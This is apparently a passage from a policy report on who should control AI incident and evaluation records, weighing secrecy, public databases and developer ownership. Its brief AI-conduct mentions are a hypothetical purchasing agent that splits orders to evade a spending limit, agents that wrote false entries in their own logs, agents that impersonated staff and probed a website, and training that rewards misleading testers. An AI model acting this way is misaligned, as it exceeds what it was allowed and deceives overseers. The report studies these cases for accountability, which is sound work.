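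Other findings, which concern encryption that people use today, remain secret. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that they led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer systems, although officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

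The case for secrecy is strong when a record describes a way to break widely used encryption. Banks, governments and phone makers need years to replace their encryption, but an attacker could use a published method at once, including on old messages they had intercepted and stored. Officials can warn people to upgrade without explaining the weakness, so they can provide most of the public benefit without publishing the details.

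However, secrecy prevents outside experts from checking the findings. Outside cryptographers could examine the lattice attack and confirm publicly that the standards still held, but for the hidden weaknesses the public has to rely on the companies and the security agencies. Goldwasser (2026), a leading cryptographer, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* for careful disclosure without slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If another laboratory finds the same weakness next month, keeping it from defenders will have gained very little time.

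A company would have difficulty getting legal protection for such findings under the 2002 Act, which covers information submitted to the Department of Homeland Security for infrastructure purposes. If the company had told only the National Security Agency, it would have to rely on other secrecy rules.

### Nuclear secrets in America and core data in China

Ordinary classification also has a limited reach. Under the rules President Obama set in 2009, officials could classify only information that the government owned, produced or controlled, so they could not simply classify a private company's logs.

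The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about designing nuclear weapons or producing the material for them as "restricted data" unless the government has cleared it for release. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone creates it, even if a private citizen worked it out from library books. A transcript in which a model produces a workable nuclear bomb design could therefore be restricted already, but a transcript about a biological weapon would not be, because the Act covers only nuclear information.

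The government tested this power in 1979, when it obtained a court order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case months later, after another publication had printed similar information. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when applied to a journalist using public sources. A similar rule for AI findings could face the same challenge.

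China's category is much wider. Its Data Security Law of 2021 defines "national core data" as data concerning national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests, and requires stricter management of it than of any other data. Companies that break the core data rules and endanger national security or other state interests can be fined up to 10 million yuan and lose their business licences. The definition could easily cover records of a serious AI failure in a power grid or bank, although the law does not name AI incident records.

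| | Protected critical infrastructure information | CIRCIA reports | US restricted data | China's national core data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a record under the rules | A company volunteers it and asks for protection | A covered organisation suffers a serious cyber incident | Its content concerns nuclear weapons or nuclear material | Its importance to the state, the economy or the public |
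| Who has the main duties | Officials and others who receive it | The organisation that suffered the incident | Anyone who holds it | The organisation that holds it |
| Effect on the company's own copy | Almost none | Two years' storage under the draft rule | Strict limits on access and sharing | Strict management by the company |

Of the four categories, China's is closest to the idea of critical national data, since it puts duties on the holder and depends on how much the data matters. But its breadth would make it harder to learn from AI failures, because the most important incidents would be the most likely to become secret. Restricted data covers a narrower subject, so it is easier to say what should stay secret.

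### Surveillance, over-classification and lost oversight

Some critics think designation would serve the industry more than the public. In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (The American Prospect), Boguslaw (2026) writes that AI industry groups have spent months seeking designation, and that it would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about US citizens. Unnamed sources told Boguslaw that the main effect would be closer surveillance of people who criticise AI.

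The evidence for that prediction is thin, since designation creates no new surveillance powers by itself. The worry is still reasonable, because Kelly and Maksimov want intelligence agencies to share threat assessments with AI companies, and those assessments could include protesters outside a data centre. Supporters can reply that the proposal concerns attacks by foreign states and criminals, and that any sharing would have to comply with existing law. A designation order could also bar agencies from collecting information on lawful protest, and this would not weaken the security case.

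Another objection is that security labels spread. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government's list of key infrastructure grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and by then included petting zoos and water parks. The Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks*, written around the start of 2024, dismissed the whole framework as unfit for regulating AI and complained that almost anything could qualify as critical infrastructure. *Critical Shrinking*, a legal analysis in the Journal of Civic Information, also warns about opaque policy that leaves the term undefined.

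Secrecy labels spread for similar reasons. Officials rarely get into trouble for classifying too much, but they might lose their careers if they release something harmful. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that security rules encouraged agencies to over-classify information and keep it from each other. An AI agency with the same incentives might classify the report on the medical supplier's agent because it described a way round a spending limit, and other developers would then never learn about the simple fix.

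Outside researchers would lose the most. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security closed the public version of its infrastructure map database, which communities and researchers had used to prepare for emergencies. If the government had classified the Hugging Face transcripts, METR's investigators would have needed security clearances to read them and official permission to publish. The public might never have learned that agents had put false entries in their own logs, a fact every other developer needs to know.

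Supporters can reasonably point to the classification rules of 2009, which forbid officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. Those rules help only if someone with access to the file is willing to object, so a secrecy law for AI would also need an independent reviewer. Secrecy can also have a time limit. A red-team finding could stay secret until developers had fixed the flaw, and a weakness in encryption until most users had switched away from the weak method, but neither reason justifies hiding an incident for decades.

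Their best answer comes from the nuclear industry. Weapon designs are secret from the moment they are created, but reports of failures at civilian power plants are mostly public, and anyone can look up the Connecticut plant's eight-hour lapse. The government has kept both rules for decades by basing secrecy on what a record contains, even though the whole industry is critical to national security. By that standard, a pathogen recipe in an evaluation transcript would be secret, but most of the log of an agent overspending on surgical gloves would not.

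## The case for public records

Advocates of public records want incident reports and evaluation results published by default. They argue that people exposed to a risk are entitled to know about it, and that outside analysts find things companies and regulators have missed.

US law already recognises a right of this kind for toxic chemicals. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and two years later Congress required many US industrial plants to report how much of each listed chemical they release. Anyone can look up a plant's reports, even if everything it releases is legal. A company can withhold a chemical's exact identity as a trade secret, but it must still disclose the general type.

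A business considering the same purchasing agent as the medical supplier has a similar interest. If it knew that the agent had split orders to get round a spending limit, it could cap the running total or choose a different product. It wouldn't need to see the supplier's stock levels or the agent's full instructions. The right to know therefore supports publishing a clear description of each failure, including the product's name. The main reason to publish logs is what outside analysts could find in them.

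Public records might also help careful companies. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, argues that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one (Bloomberg Government, *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025).

### What the public databases contain

McGregor began the AI Incident Database in 2018 as a spreadsheet. Anyone can now submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors review it and attach it to an incident. One incident can have dozens of reports. AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, works similarly but also includes disputes, such as complaints that a company trained a model on a competitor's images. AIAAIC publishes most of its data free but limits data on impacts to premium members.

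The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software rather than editors to collect news stories from around the world and label them as incidents, where harm has occurred, or hazards, where it plausibly could. The software applies the hazard label broadly. On 1 December 2026, for example, it gave that label to an announcement that Nvidia and SpaceX planned to put a data centre into orbit. One reason was that the data centre might create space debris.

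| Database | Size | How entries get in |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 6,173 reports in May 2026; the newest incident in mid-November was number 1828 | Anyone submits, editors review |
| AIAAIC | 905 incidents in May 2024 | Anyone submits, editors review |
| OECD monitor | About 19,533 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 | Software gathers and labels news stories |

The sizes of the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor are hard to compare. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gives the report total for the AI Incident Database, and 1828 is an identification number, not an exact count of incidents. The OECD monitor gained about 600 entries in roughly the three weeks after 12 November, four times as many as the AI Incident Database added from May to July.

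All three databases depend mostly on the press, so they miss incidents that journalists don't report. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database by May 2024, and that the database's most common sources were American and European news outlets. The United States accounted for nearly half of AIAAIC's incidents. The two databases shared only six data fields, which makes them hard to combine.

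An editor's curiosity can affect which incidents a database records. Atherton (2026), who edits the database, writes in *AI Incident Roundup* that the summer's additions included a cluster from Kosovo because reports of manipulated media around an election there prompted a search back through local coverage. The search preserved incidents that the foreign press had largely ignored, but Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

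The more serious gap is in technical evidence, such as logs and model versions, which companies rarely supply. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and found only 48 with a tagged public response from a company or other organization involved. Editors began seeking these responses in 2023, but only 5.8% of new incidents since then had received one.

Richards and colleagues also describe how published investigations support further research. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, official bodies released detailed reports on the crash. A researcher used these and other public accounts to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational ones. Few entries in the database have comparable documentation.

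Incident 1828 shows how little even a well-informed victim may be able to publish. Epoch AI, a research organisation, disclosed in November that AI agents had interacted with its staff and website in late October. The agents had impersonated staff and tried to exploit the website. Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, had been running them in its own evaluations and had not told Epoch beforehand. Epoch left out the models' names because it could not verify them, so a business reading the report cannot tell whether it uses one of those models.

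McGregor, the database's founder, had hoped that companies and governments would fill such gaps by contributing their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor concludes that after eight years this has not happened on the scale intended, largely because companies fear lawsuits. A public database that relies on voluntary contributions is therefore likely to remain a collection of news stories, so advocates of public records also need a legal duty to report.

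### Reports from beyond the frontier developers

The state laws put that duty on a few very large developers. Matias and Zhang (2026) think this is too narrow. Their October memo for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, responds to New York's RAISE Act, which covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them.

Matias and Zhang argue that these thresholds are a poor guide to what an agent can do. They would look instead at how independently it acts, what tools it has and where people use it. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that copies itself between machines, and that the worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. A duty that applies only to frontier developers would not cover an attack like this.

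Reporting by developers alone could also miss incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the medical supplier had run such a model on its own server, the original developer would have had no log of the overspending and might never have heard about it. The memo therefore proposes that reporting cover the whole deployment supply chain, including businesses such as the software firm that built the agent and the supplier that used it.

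More reporters would also mean more inconsistent reports. Matias and Zhang call for standards for the first report and the later analysis, tools that make reporting cheaper, and strong rules on documenting conflicts of interest. They warn that some training methods reward a model for misleading testers and investigators, and that nobody has a reliable way to minimise this. Publication would not solve that problem, because publishing a false log does not correct it.

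The memo is mainly about who should report, and a confidential safety body could adopt most of its suggestions, but it still helps the case for openness. If thousands of businesses run agents that no developer can observe, much of the evidence will come from customers and bystanders, who need somewhere to send it and a way to find out whether others have seen the same thing.

### How the FDA publishes reports of harm

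Public databases of this sort have existed in medicine for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs two main ones, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) for drugs and the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE) for devices. An adverse event report describes possible harm to a patient, and the person filing it does not have to prove the cause.

| | FAERS | MAUDE |
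|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Drug manufacturers, and firms that pack or distribute drugs | Device manufacturers, importers, and facilities such as hospitals and nursing homes |
| Main deadlines | 15 days for serious, unexpected events; other events in periodic batches | Usually 30 days for manufacturers, or five working days if urgent action is needed; ten working days for hospitals |
| Who may also report | Patients, families, doctors and other health workers | The same |
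| What the public can see | Coded data on the drug, the reaction, the outcome, and the patient's age and sex | The device, its manufacturer and a written account of the event |
| What the FDA withholds | Names and written accounts, though it releases redacted reports on request | Identities of patients and of hospitals that report, and trade secrets |

The reporting duty covers patients' complaints indirectly. If someone tells a drug manufacturer that its pill caused a seizure, the company must pass the report on, though it can deny that the pill was responsible.

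Device manufacturers must also report some near misses. They have 30 days to tell the FDA about a malfunction that hurt no one but would probably cause death or serious injury if it recurred. A similar rule for AI agents could cover the order that the wholesaler's clerk cancelled in March, if the law counted financial loss as a serious harm.

The FDA names the product but protects the identity of the person or hospital that reported the problem. This approach would suit an industry with few frontier developers better than aviation's anonymous reports would, because it never promises the manufacturer anonymity. It also gives the manufacturer less reason to report voluntarily, so it depends on a legal duty to report.

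Outsiders use the data. In May 2008 the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US nonprofit, analysed reports about varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. The FDA had already warned about suicidal thoughts among patients, but the institute drew attention to reports of blackouts, seizures and accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration promptly barred pilots and air traffic controllers from taking the drug.

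In 2016 a trial of about 8,000 smokers found no significant increase in serious psychiatric problems among those who took varenicline, and the FDA removed its most prominent warning about these problems. The trial was not designed to determine whether the drug caused accidents. Public reports had led people to take sensible precautions quickly, but testing whether the drug was causing the psychiatric symptoms required a controlled experiment.

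### One signal calculation

Analysts search these databases for signals, meaning a drug and a symptom that appear together more often than expected. One simple method, the proportional reporting ratio, divides the share of one drug's reports that mention a symptom by the share of all other drugs' reports that mention it.

Suppose a database holds 200 reports on drug A, and 20 of them mention fainting. It also holds 10,000 reports on all other drugs, and 100 of those mention fainting.

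- Drug A: 20 / 200 = 0.10
- All other drugs: 100 / 10,000 = 0.01
- Proportional reporting ratio: 0.10 / 0.01 = 10

If drug A's reports had resembled those for other drugs, only about two of the 200 would have mentioned fainting. Drug A easily meets a common rule of thumb for flagging a combination for review, which requires that the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a standard statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation.

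The ratio is calculated without knowing how many people took the drug, so a ratio of 10 does not mean that drug A makes people ten times as likely to faint. Suppose a million people took drug A, so the database has one fainting report for every 50,000 of them. Drug B has 500 reports, five of which mention fainting, so its ratio is close to 1 and nobody flags it. But if only 10,000 people took drug B, the database has one fainting report for every 2,000 of them, 25 times the rate for drug A. Both rates also leave out any fainting that nobody reported.

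The ratio can also move when nothing about the drug has changed. If a television programme about drug A prompts 30 more patients to report fainting, the ratio becomes (50 / 230) / 0.01, or about 22. If instead 1,800 more patients report that the pills taste bitter, the share mentioning fainting drops to 20 in 2,000 and the ratio falls to 1. A search for high ratios would then miss the fainting reports, even though all 20 are still on record.

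Duplicates cause a similar problem, because a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same event. If the 20 fainting reports concerned only five patients, removing the duplicates would leave five fainting reports out of 185 and reduce the ratio to 2.7. The possible link would still be worth checking, but the evidence for it would be much weaker.

So investigators use a high ratio to decide where to look. They then have to read the individual reports, check whether the patients had other illnesses or took other drugs, and compare people who took the drug with similar people who did not.

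### What an AI database would need

To run the same calculation on order-splitting by purchasing agents, an analyst would need reports that consistently contain a few basic facts:

- **The product and its version.** A report that blames "an AI agent" is like a medical report that blames "a pill".
- **A shared code for the failure.** One person might write "split orders" and another "evaded approval". MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether language models can sort reports into standard categories as consistently as experts.
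- **A way to recognise duplicates.** Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, note that editors at the AI Incident Database match new reports to incidents by hand. They propose software that ranks the likeliest matches for an editor to check.
- **A large stock of ordinary reports.** The ratio compares one product's reports with everyone else's, so it needs the dull failures too. A collection of newsworthy events says little about which complaints are unusually common.

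Measuring risk would also require exposure data, such as how many purchasing tasks each agent had carried out. Developers usually have some of these figures but rarely publish them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) suggests estimating trends in exposure and harm separately. If harm doubled while use tripled, harm per use would have fallen. Under the framework, analysts would decline to classify a trend if the plausible estimates differed by more than a factor of 100.

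Governments can collect such data about AI, as California does for self-driving cars. The state requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and miles driven each year, and it publishes these reports. Outsiders can therefore calculate collisions per mile without a company's help, but they can't calculate an equivalent rate for AI purchasing agents.

### The device reports missing from the public database

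Public databases can mislead people if officials leave out records without saying so. From the late 1990s, the FDA let some device manufacturers report familiar problems in periodic summaries instead of one at a time, which saved work for the companies and the agency. But the summaries went into a separate internal database, so someone searching MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, would not find them.

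After a surgical stapler locked up during an appendix operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, for similar cases and found nothing. In March 2019 Kaiser Health News reported that manufacturers had sent at least 1.1 million incidents to an internal FDA database since 2016. In 2016 alone, the internal database received nearly 10,000 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while MAUDE received 84, so the public could see less than 1% of that year's stapler reports.

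The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released its old records, which covered about 5.7 million incidents going back to 1999. It later moved surgical staplers for internal use into a stricter regulatory category. Anyone who had calculated a reporting ratio for staplers from MAUDE before the release would have used badly incomplete numbers without knowing it.

Regulators can allow summary reporting and still keep a useful public record. A later FDA programme lets manufacturers of many devices summarise malfunctions quarterly, but the summaries appear in the public MAUDE database and include the number of events each one covers. California's anonymised annual report on AI incidents could likewise include the number of reports the state received and the number it left out of its analysis. If the report gives only a narrative summary, Californians will be unable to judge what is missing.

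### Unverified reports and publicity

Publishing unverified reports can be unfair to companies. A customer may blame a model for a mistake in the surrounding software or name the wrong model, and a rival might file complaints in bad faith. Editors at the AI Incident Database deal with this partly by using "reportedly" or "allegedly" in many of their headlines. A government database could go further by marking whether the developer or an investigator had confirmed each report and printing the company's reply beside it.

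Waiting until someone has verified a report would be fairer to the company but could leave other customers exposed for months. A short wait for the company's reply seems reasonable when an allegation involves little immediate danger, but it is much harder to justify if agents are still overspending other people's money.

A badly designed reporting duty could also produce many reports of little value. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping disclosure requirements can burden companies without yielding much useful information. He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. The Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national database, would require reports of the most serious events and keep near-miss reports voluntary. The medical supplier's March near miss would probably go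 unreported under either plan.

Counts based on publicity are a bigger problem for existing databases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared the AI Incident Database with California's mandatory collision reports from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded zero to four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded zero to 22 collisions. The monthly figures had a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

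Some of the mismatch was inevitable, because the press-based database also included Tesla crashes with a human supervising and a few incidents in other states. But its monthly counts were still a poor substitute for the mandatory reports. They missed changes that were plain in the official record, including shifts in 2020 and 2023 that the researchers think reflect the pandemic and the suspension of Cruise, a large operator.

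Chatbot conversations about self-harm show the opposite effect, in which a single source outweighs the rest. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among US users who had asked for support. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all the increase came from three entries that each described many users, one of which drew on OpenAI's own statement about its users. That range may well be closer to the scale of the problem than a count of news stories, but the increase from 2024 reflects new disclosures more than changes in chatbots.

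Press coverage and databases can also amplify each other. In early 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline said a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale. The post may have been right about the trend, but it was an informal reading of a database built largely from news stories. The OECD's figures can be misread in a similar way. Bloomberg Government reported that the OECD's incident count rose almost 50% between April and October 2025, while the OECD notes on its own page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

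These are good reasons not to publish rankings of companies by raw counts, but they do not justify withholding the individual reports. A business deciding whether to trust a purchasing agent could learn from one well-documented case of order-splitting, even if nobody knew how common it was.

### Delayed and partial publication

Even an accurate report may contain details that would help attackers, as red-team findings often do. Test questions published with evaluation results can also end up in a later model's training data and inflate its score.

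Supporters of openness can answer with delay. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often tell its maker privately and agree to publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. The deadline gives the maker time to repair the flaw and a reason not to ignore it. The same approach could work for the medical supplier's agent:

| Time | What the public sees | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
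| Within a week of the report | Product and version, type of failure, amount lost, whether anyone has confirmed it | The way to trigger the failure; the supplier's name |
| After the repair, or after 90 days at the latest | How the agent split the orders, why the check failed, what the developer changed, the developer's reply | Prices, customer details and the full log |
| Later, on application | Nothing further | Researchers who accept security rules can study a redacted log |

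A single deadline would not suit every record. Weak encryption takes far longer to replace than a spending check, and a pathogen recipe would have to stay secret permanently. For evaluations, a developer could report that the agent kept to its limit in 194 of 200 simulated tasks, give the model version and describe the tasks in general terms, but withhold the exact questions for use in future tests.

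Partial publication also depends on competent redaction. South Korea's Ministry of Justice masked personal details in the parole hearing records it published, but people could get round the masking with AI tools or by copying and pasting the text. According to the OECD monitor, this exposed the personal data of 507 people for more than a year. An agent's log could contain thousands of pages of such details, so publishing short structured summaries would be much safer than redacting the log.

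A company could turn a delay into secrecy by repeatedly claiming that the repair is unfinished. A public index would make this harder. As soon as a report arrived, the index would list its date, the general type of failure, the reason for withholding the rest and the date when that reason expires. In the rare cases where even the type of failure is sensitive, the index could give only a running total of reports. With such an index, Kwazneski would have seen that the FDA held thousands of stapler reports outside MAUDE, and could have asked for them.

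## The case for leaving the records with developers

Defenders of developer ownership start from the fact that companies pay for these records. A developer hires the testers, writes the tasks and buys the computing power, so it expects to keep the results and decide who reads them.

### What a developer could lose

Suppose the developer of the medical supplier's purchasing agent spent three months building simulated wholesalers, writing the 200 tasks and finding out which instructions made the agent overspend. A rival with the full evaluation report could copy all of this work in a week without paying for the research. The developer would then have less reason to fund such research again.

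Publishing the tasks can also ruin the test, since later models may train on them. The developer would then have to write new tasks and could no longer easily compare new scores with old ones.

The argument about candour is harder to assess. An engineer who expects outsiders to read a red-team finding may write less of it down, and a manager may approve gentler tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly opposes rules that would make a developer report a problem to the government once it has told another developer about it, on the grounds that companies would then tell each other less. But developers also have their own reasons to test thoroughly, since a fault costs far less to fix before release than after thousands of customers have lost money. A law can also require the tests, as the EU's does,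 though it can't make a company search hard for faults.

Some of the information also belongs to other people. Developers license data and hire outside testers under non-disclosure agreements. These agreements usually allow disclosures that a law compels, but they may not allow a report that the law merely encourages, so a developer that volunteered one could breach its contract. Martinez, writing in the American University Business Law Review, notes that California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from documents they publish, but presumably not from those they send only to the state.

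### What companies share through the Frontier Model Forum

Supporters of developer ownership say that developers already share the findings that matter most. Their main example is the voluntary information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed in March 2025. It covers flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities.

The agreement also limits how the recipient may use the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including safety evaluations, better defences, incident planning and safety research. A member that learns of a weakness in a rival's model may check its own model for the same weakness, but may not use the information to build a more attractive product. This restriction addresses the copying problem, and a public database could not easily impose it.

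The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes early briefings based on material that members had already published, including jailbreaks found by Anthropic. By February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the arrangement to develop guidance on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes.

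The update gives neither the number of exchanges nor an example of a fault that a member fixed because of one. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether or how the Forum enforces it. The channel probably does some good, but almost all the public evidence for this comes from the organisation that runs it.

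Developers seem most willing to share when they have a common commercial interest. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a web article citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed in April 2026 to pool methods for detecting Chinese companies that copy their models. Such copying costs all three money. A developer has much less to gain from telling its rivals that its agent overspent.

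The incidents of 2026 also count against the claim that companies already share enough. GovAI found that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Hugging Face does not belong to the Forum, so a warning sent through the Forum's private channel would not have reached it. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) notes that other AI companies disclosed their own incidents after OpenAI did. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in September, far more than the public knew about.

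The Frontier Model Forum has never claimed to replace official reporting. In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, it said that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Its director, Chris Meserole, nevertheless wants governments to strengthen existing channels before they create new institutions. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a House subcommittee, he also asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may share under antitrust law and on when information that companies volunteer to agencies might become public.

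This channel probably would not have helped the medical supplier. The Forum limits sharing to serious risks to national security and public safety, which would not include $18,000 of surgical gloves. Even if the developer had been a member and shared the finding, the thousands of businesses using purchasing agents would not have received the warning.

### What counts as a trade secret

Companies often describe all their internal records as proprietary, but the law protects only some of them. Under the federal definition in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any kind of business or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions:

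- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

Proper means of learning a trade secret include reverse engineering and working it out independently. A rival that writes its own purchasing tasks has not stolen the developer's, even if the two sets turn out much alike.

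The evaluation report on the purchasing agent contains five items, and this definition applies to them differently. One is the elicitation method, which testers use to get the best performance a model is capable of. Suppose the developer found that the agent's success rate on difficult orders rose from 40% to 85% when it had a certain set of tools, a second attempt at each task and a carefully worded prompt.

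| Item in the report | Can the developer keep it secret? | What could a rival gain? | Does it plausibly qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score: 194 of 200 tasks within the limit | Only until it publishes or advertises the score | A target to beat, which it could also estimate by testing the product | Usually not |
| The 200 test questions | Yes, if testers and contractors must keep them confidential | The cost of writing them, and material to train on | Yes, unless they come from a public test |
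| Elicitation method | Yes | A better product as well as a better test | Yes; this is the strongest claim |
| Raw transcripts | Partly, since some details may already be public | The agent's instructions, its tool design and examples of its reasoning | Often in part, and sometimes as a collection |
| The fact that the spending check failed | Hard once customers have seen it happen | A warning not to build the same check | Weakly, if at all |

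Transcripts are the most difficult item. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined* confirms that a combination of information can qualify as a trade secret. A large collection of transcripts could also help a rival with distillation, which means training one model on another's output. That gives some support to OpenAI's decision to limit how much of its agents' reasoning METR could quote. But a few lines showing that an agent split an order would be nearly useless for distillation, and the developer could remove the surrounding instructions and tool details.

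It is hard to say whether the failed safeguard counts as a trade secret. A rival who learns that a per-order check doesn't work can avoid wasting time on one, and courts have sometimes protected this sort of knowledge. But the medical supplier and the wholesaler already know what the agent did, and the developer's main reason for hiding the failure is that customers might leave. If that reason were enough, almost any product defect could become a trade secret. A developer would have a better claim to keep secret the exact wording that triggers the failure.

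Trade secrecy matters more to AI developers than to many other companies. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that other intellectual property law gives AI technology relatively little protection, so companies increasingly rely on trade secret claims against competitors and former employees. Still, a company is not entitled to refuse a regulator solely because the information is a trade secret. Legislatures can demand such information, and the Constitution affects what they may do with it afterwards.

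### When disclosure becomes a taking of property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held for the first time that this protection can cover trade secrets that state law treats as property.

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data that it needed to register its pesticides. The law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) show much of this data to the public and use it when assessing competitors' products. The Court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, and the answer depended on the date:

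- **Before 22 October 1972**, the pesticide law contained no promise of secrecy for this data. Disclosure was not a taking, even though another law punished officials who leaked trade secrets without authority.
- **From then until 30 September 1978**, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the law promised to keep it confidential. Disclosing it could be a taking.
- **From 1 October 1978**, the law told companies in advance how the agency might use and disclose their data. A company that submitted data on those terms had nothing to complain about.

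Even for the middle period, Monsanto's remedy was to seek compensation afterwards, so the Court overturned an order that had stopped the agency from using and releasing the data.

So if Congress wants to publish AI evaluation results, it should say so before developers submit them. Representative Moran's bill would promise developers confidentiality. A later Congress could drop that promise for new reports, but it might have to pay developers if it published trade secrets from the old ones.

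The Monsanto ruling has a limit that helps developers. Monsanto received a valuable benefit for its data, permission to sell pesticides, but American AI developers do not need permission to release a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the ability to sell raisins as a special government benefit of this kind. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. A duty to publish an elicitation method, with nothing given in return, might therefore be vulnerable. A duty to publish the number of unauthorised orders looks much safer, because that number is unlikely to be a trade secret.

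The pesticide law also shows how a government can publish safety data without giving it away to competitors. For new active ingredients, the 1978 rules barred the agency for ten years from using the original company's data to support a rival's application without that company's permission. For the next five years, a rival could rely on the data only if it offered to pay. The agency could give health and safety data to members of the public, but not to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies unless the data's owner agreed.

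The Court noted that Monsanto kept expanding its research after these rules took effect. This is some evidence against the prediction that companies will test less when outsiders can read the results. It is limited because Monsanto could not sell a pesticide without submitting tests, whereas an American AI developer can test less and still release its model.

### When disclosure becomes compelled speech

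The First Amendment also limits what a government can make a company say. Courts have usually been lenient toward laws that require a company to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about its own products, but they are much stricter when a law makes a company express a view.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on their content rules. Companies had to state whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and four other categories, and how they dealt with posts in each. A lower court had treated these reports as factual. The Ninth Circuit held that the reporting requirements made companies reveal opinions on contested subjects and probably violated the First Amendment, even though the state wanted only transparency.

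The court did not decide whether California could require companies to submit their terms of service and describe how they enforce them. In *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law* (2024), a post on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman argues that the law's remaining requirement to disclose terms of service also has serious constitutional defects.

A newer ruling from the same court is more encouraging for regulators. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that in November 2026 the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* describes how, at the hearing in January, the judges tried to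 distinguish standardised factual data from narratives that depend on judgement.

An incident report can contain both facts and judgements. "The agent placed four orders of $4,500 without approval" is a fact that the company can check. Deciding whether the agent was deceptive, or whether its behaviour shows a higher catastrophic risk, takes judgement, and California's law requires developers to address both questions. A state that wants a lasting reporting rule should ask first for dates, versions, actions and losses.

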